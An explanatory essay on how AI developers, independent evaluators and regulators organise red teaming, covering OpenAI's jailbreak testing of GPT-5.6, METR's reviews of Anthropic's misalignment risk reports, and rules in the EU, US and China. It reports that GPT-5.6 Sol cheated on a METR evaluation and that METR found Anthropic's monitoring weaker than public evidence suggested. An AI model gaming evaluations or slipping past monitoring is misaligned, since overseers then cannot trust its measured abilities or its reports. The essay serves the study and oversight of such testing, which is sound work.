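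The search was for universal jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI worries about these more than about single failures because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needs a new jailbreak for every exchange will make slow progress.

OpenAI tried its strongest automated jailbreak on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks in the first round of testing. It succeeded on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, though that result applies only to this one attack.

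Four private red teaming organisations began work on 3 June and continued for more than a month, using human experts and automated methods. They saw things a real attacker can't, such as the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and the filters' live decisions. OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch.

The UK AI Security Institute had similar access and could also read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. In every round of testing, it found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute reported. OpenAI released the model even though the institute expects more testing to uncover similar ones.

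The 700,000 GPU hours measure only how much effort went into testing, and a second team still found serious failures quickly. This doesn't show that the institute's staff beat OpenAI's software, because OpenAI doesn't explain how the institute found its jailbreaks, and the institute may well have used automation too.

OpenAI went ahead because it relies on several layers of protection and can suspend accounts that keep probing. It also argues that the model currently helps defenders more than attackers. Its monitoring system flagged 94.8% of the cases in a deliberately difficult biology test and 80.6% in the equivalent cybersecurity test. OpenAI itself decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

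The system card omits much of what an outsider would need to judge the human part of the programme. It doesn't name the four organisations or give the number of testers, their hours, their qualifications or their pay. It also leaves out how many failures they found, how much of their work was automated, and what result would have delayed the launch. A fuller internal document, the Safeguards Report, went to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI didn't publish it because some details could help attackers.

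That is a good reason to withhold working attacks and the weak points of a filter. But developers could safely publish how much testing they did and how many failures they found. Knowing that twelve people worked for 900 hours and found 31 failures (invented figures) probably wouldn't help an attacker.

OpenAI retests after it blocks a reported jailbreak and continues automated attacks after launch. The card doesn't specify which later changes would bring the outside testers back. Under the governance framework, OpenAI runs lighter evaluations when it updates a model and decides every six months whether to update the safety report for its most capable models. It can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This saves paperwork, but customers may keep using the older model long after its successor is released.

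### Outside testers and their terms

OpenAI chose the four private organisations. It values long relationships with testers because returning testers don't have to start from scratch with each model, but a tester who depends on repeat work may hesitate to embarrass the client.

| Form of testing | Who chooses the testers | Access | Time | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited organisations (GPT-5.6) | The developer | More than a real attacker has | Over a month | Not disclosed |
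| University labs in Microsoft's alliance | Microsoft | Not disclosed | No fixed deliverables | Not disclosed, but the money is unrestricted |
| Independent evaluators such as METR | Evaluator and developer agree | Internal documents, sometimes data and interviews | Up to 11 weeks in one case | Conclusions, with evidence subject to redaction |
| Government institutes | The government, by agreement with the developer | May include models without safeguards | Up to 30 days before release under a voluntary US scheme | The government decides |
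| Uninvited researchers | Themselves | What any customer gets | Until the developer closes the account | Free in principle, with some legal risk |

Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) on 27 July 2026. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that no internal team has all the languages, regional knowledge and specialist skills that testing now needs. Microsoft funded 18 university labs on six continents and is also building a network of specialists who can join its red team's work directly.

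The EXTRA gifts are small. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that the University of Washington received $25,000, and NYU (2026) reports the same sum for its Alignment Research Group. If all 18 labs received that much, the total was $450,000. By comparison, Microsoft paid over $20 million in a year for 2,531 reports of security flaws in its products, or about $7,900 per report (eSecurity Planet, *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*). An EXTRA gift is therefore worth roughly three of Microsoft's payments. Those payments covered software in general, and the 562 people who earned them didn't need an invitation.

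The gifts are unrestricted, so Microsoft can't use them to direct a lab's research, and a lab has no duty to test a Microsoft product. The announcement doesn't promise access to one. It also gives no terms for the network of specialists, who may have more influence on Microsoft's testing than the labs do. A specialist should ask about pay, access and publication before joining.

Government institutes can test things that a company would not want to show a university. On 5 May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow testing before and after release, and developers may supply models with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots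 toward safety* (2026) adds that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier deals with OpenAI and Anthropic. *US to evaluate upcoming models* notes that the government didn't disclose the details.

Some developers also help design the tests. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes the company's work with the US government to develop methods, datasets and workflows. Microsoft's engineers know a great deal about attacking AI systems, so excluding them would be wasteful. But somebody else should choose the final test cases, or Microsoft will know in advance much of what its models will face.

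The US centre has become harder to rely on since then. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the centre had $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politicians could mute the centre's findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money and attention.

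### What METR could see and publish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, offers the best public record of what an outside reviewer can do with deep access. Its October 2026 review covered one section of Anthropic's latest risk report, a 186-page document that *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains. In that section, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims.

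METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but it attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities and little to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A safety case that relies on limited abilities stops holding as those abilities grow, so it may not cover the next model.

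METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The October review followed a disagreement in May, when METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that a section of an earlier report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic had cooperated by giving METR non-public material for that review too, and METR still published its criticism. But METR had no power to delay a release, and Anthropic could have ignored its findings.

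An evaluator's own report is useful even when the developer summarizes the findings, as OpenAI's system card shows. METR measured how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete by itself, but the model cheated so often that METR didn't consider the result robust. OpenAI reports this in its summary and suggests that the cheating may reflect better instruction following and greater persistence. METR published its full report, so readers can compare it with OpenAI's summary.

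The right to publish can still be narrow. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff used internal data and interviews to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own conclusions depended on the redacted material, according to a German version of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR published its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence behind them, as thezvi also notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

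Anthropic's stated reason was to keep other AI developers from getting information that could help them advance, while OpenAI withheld its Safeguards Report to keep details from attackers. A company could use either reason as an excuse, so a reviewer should ask which one applies to each redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of four developers, stated that, with noted exceptions, nothing redacted had been important to its conclusions. Readers can tell from a short statement like this how far they have to trust the evaluator.

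### Protecting testers whom nobody invited

An uninvited researcher who makes a chatbot produce something dangerous looks like a criminal to the developer's monitoring software. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that terms of service written to deter misuse also discourage honest research, because researchers fear being sued or losing their accounts. Developers' access programmes don't solve the problem, since a developer can favour researchers it expects to be friendly.

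Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make a legal commitment not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the developer's rules for disclosing flaws. They also proposed a technical commitment to protect these testers from losing their accounts. To identify them, a developer could let universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers, or provide a fair appeal after a suspension.

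One objection is that attackers would claim to be researchers. This is less of a problem for the legal commitment, because a court or company can check afterwards what the person did and whether they reported it. It is more serious for the technical commitment, because if a model can help someone build a weapon, the developer has to act before it knows the user's motives. The most the developer can safely offer is an appeal a week later.

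Researchers' existing legal protection is limited, though some argue it is enough. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But a company can still sue a researcher or close their account, and it is unclear how far the policy covers someone who tests a chatbot for prejudice. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to support an exemption for AI research from a rule against bypassing digital locks, reasoning that the obstacles came largely from the platforms' own controls and not from that rule. That is a reason to seek promises of protection from developers rather than a change in copyright law.

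OpenAI's trusted access programmes let security researchers who verify their identity use GPT-5.6 for sensitive defensive work that the company blocks for other customers. But OpenAI still decides who qualifies, and the programmes are for people who use the model for research, not those looking for faults in the model itself.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer to the original proposal. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing or publishing their findings. The evaluators must avoid disrupting the service, misusing private data or endangering the public. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These limits make sense after the July 2026 incident, in which a test put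 outsiders at risk. The promise covers evaluators looking for the severe risks the code addresses, so it might not protect someone who studies insulting replies.

### When a developer owns the best attack software

Legal protection won't help outside testers much if they lack good tools. OpenAI has kept GPT-Red to itself, so nobody outside the company can use it to attack a hospital's or a bank's chatbot. OpenAI's customers benefit from models trained to resist GPT-Red, and OpenAI gains an advantage over rivals whose models haven't faced the same attacks. But outside evaluators can't run GPT-Red on other companies' models or check which weaknesses it misses in OpenAI's.

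A developer can share some of the benefit of such software without releasing it. The developer could run the attacker on its own computers, using scenarios that a government institute chooses, and give the institute all the results, including the failed attempts. The institute would then learn what the attacker can do without holding a copy that someone might steal.

In 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy the company behind Promptfoo, a widely used tool for testing applications built on language models. OpenAI said the company's customers included more than a quarter of the Fortune 500. TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier* reports Promptfoo's own count of 130,000 monthly active users. OpenAI plans to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that use AI agents.

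Suppose the furniture shop uses Promptfoo to compare a chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model with one that runs on a competitor's. OpenAI, which now owns Promptfoo, would profit if the first one won. There is no evidence that OpenAI has biased the tool, and Promptfoo has promised to keep supporting a range of models. Promptfoo remains open source, so anyone can inspect the code or copy it to develop a separate version.

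An open licence keeps the existing code open, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to put its best new attacks in the free version. Over several years, the free tool could fall behind the paid platform without anyone breaking a promise, and the users least able to afford their own red team would be the last to notice. A shop that compares suppliers should therefore run at least two tools with different owners and read a sample of the conversations itself.

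### What the rules require in late 2026

#### European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most powerful ones. Their developers must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

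The Act does not specify who must do adversarial testing. An annex calls for a description of "internal and/or external" adversarial testing, so a developer could use only its own staff, and the text does not rule out using only software. The article sets no qualifications for testers.

The code of practice fills some of these gaps for developers who sign it. Its safety chapter asks for evaluation teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, and gives examples of suitable backgrounds, such as a relevant doctorate or three years of applied experience. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It also requires independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. The code doesn't set a minimum share of human testing. Signing is voluntary, but a developer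 that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it meets Article 55.

#### United States

The 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to give the federal government their red-teaming results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and no federal law has replaced that duty.

In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Participation is voluntary, and the government can't approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials finalised the testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that they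 still hadn't published it, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it included human red teamers.

On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems. This is a sensible way to get findings to people with the power to act on them. But the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can pick an auditor it likes.

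The accord also has no enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". The firm also describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at AI companies. A developer that exaggerated its testing might face more legal risk from existing law against such practices than from the accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that a federal task force announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which means by early February 2027.

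California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. With each new model, they must also summarise their assessments and disclose how far third parties took part. The act doesn't require anyone to hire a third party or a human red teamer, but a developer can be penalised for breaking its own published framework.

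The California act also protects employees who assess these risks and report a serious danger. This protection could be important to a red teamer whose manager suppresses a finding, but it may not cover contractors or crowd workers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law largely follows California's and relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Anthropic has since drafted a federal bill. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes criticism from Nathan Calvin, who thought the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. In reply, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed to the company's support for California's law.

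#### China

China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets basic security requirements for generative AI services and took effect in November 2025. The prefix "GB/T" marks it as a recommended standard, but few providers of public services can ignore it, because they have to pass a security assessment before they can register.

The standard grew out of TC260-003, a 2024 technical document that set numerical thresholds for manual and automated checks. People had to review the answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. Keyword searches and classifiers each had to check another 1,000 or more, with the same pass mark. For training data, people had to sample at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96% had to pass. Software had to sample at least 10% of the total, with a pass mark of 98%. The model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions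 and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones.

These figures guarantee people a role, which none of the Western rules do, but the role is small and narrow. At two minutes each, one person could read 1,000 answers in about 33 hours. The questions come from a prepared bank, so people score a benchmark rather than look for new ways to make the model fail. A provider may also carry out the assessment itself.

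#### The rules side by side

| Rule | Requires attacks on the model | Human share | Testers' skill | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not required |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if the developer signs | Not fixed | Examples of suitable backgrounds | External evaluators, with exceptions |
| White House accord | Not specifically | Not fixed | Not fixed | Outside auditor, chosen by the company |
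| California's act | No, but developers must explain their assessments | Not fixed | Not fixed | Developers must disclose any outside role |
| New York's act | No, similar to California's | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not required |
| China's standard and its 2024 source | Prepared questions | Minimum manual sample | Not fixed | Not required |

A sensible rule on how much of the testing people must do would be hard to write. Suppose the experts who found eight of the furniture chatbot's 15 known failures sent only 200 messages, while the software sent 10,000. People would then account for about 2% of the messages but more than half of the failures. A legal minimum of 10% of messages would force the shop to pay for about 900 more human messages, whether or not they were useful. A better rule would require developers to disclose who tested, for how long, with what skills and with what results,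 and to have people check a random sample of the automated scores.

### Whether the rules produce "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues used the phrase "security theater" for red teaming that reassures people without making them safer. A practical test is whether bad results would have led to any action; if not, the exercise was for show.

OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.6 partly meets this standard. The automated search and the outside testers found real failures, and OpenAI changed its safeguards in response, which clearly improved the product. But the public doesn't know what result would have stopped the launch, or whether any result could have delayed it. OpenAI released the model even though a government institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing.

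The White House accord is the rule most open to the charge. A company could hire a lenient auditor, receive a bad report and release the model anyway, and outsiders could only complain. California's act is stronger because it makes companies keep their published promises. But a developer with a vague framework has made few promises it could break, so the act could reward the companies that promise least.

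China sets numerical pass marks, and a service that falls short of them can't register. But a provider can prepare for the kinds of question in the test bank. A 90% pass mark also allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, however bad they are.

The EU has the strongest answer on paper. The Commission can fine a developer, ask it to reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw a model from the market, so someone other than the developer can act on a bad result. But these powers are only a few months old, and the charge will start to apply to the EU too if the Commission accepts long reports without ever ordering its own evaluation.

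### Who should organise the testing

A developer knows its system best, can test it earliest and is the only one that can repair it. It can also pay for huge automated searches. But every week of delay costs it money, and it has an interest in keeping embarrassing subjects out of the tests. A regulator can demand access and stop a release, and it doesn't profit from the launch. However, it may lack staff or bend to political pressure, and any numbers it writes into a rule will soon be out of date. A public tester can also weaken quickly, as the US centre's troubles show.

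An independent body such as METR can disagree in public and keep its experts from one government to the next. Its access to models depends on developers' goodwill unless the law guarantees it, and it can't order anyone to do anything. Its independence depends on who pays. If each developer hires its own evaluator, lenient evaluators will get the most work. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and the regulator or a separate board could assign an evaluator to each model.

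The best arrangement is probably for the developer to run most of the testing, human and automated, and for an independent body to control part of it. That body would choose its own testers, add subjects to the scope and publish its conclusions with a note on what the developer redacted. The regulator would guarantee the body's access and have the power to delay a release. This would cost more and delay launch by some weeks. It would also expose more people to dangerous details, so the riskiest biological and cyber tests should stay with a few vetted organisations.

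The main doubt is whether the independent body would find enough problems that developers miss. The UK institute's jailbreaks and METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring suggest it would, but both come from organisations with unusual expertise. If less skilled evaluators mostly found problems developers already knew about, a small public institute with strong legal powers would be a better use of the money.

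The furniture shop can't wait for any of this and is too small to inspect its supplier's model, but it can put some of the same protections in its contract. The supplier should allow the shop to test the chatbot by attacking it, give two weeks' notice before changing the underlying model, and name a person who will respond when the shop reports a failure. The shop should also keep the right to return to the previous version, because being able to delay a release is of little use if the old chatbot is no longer available.
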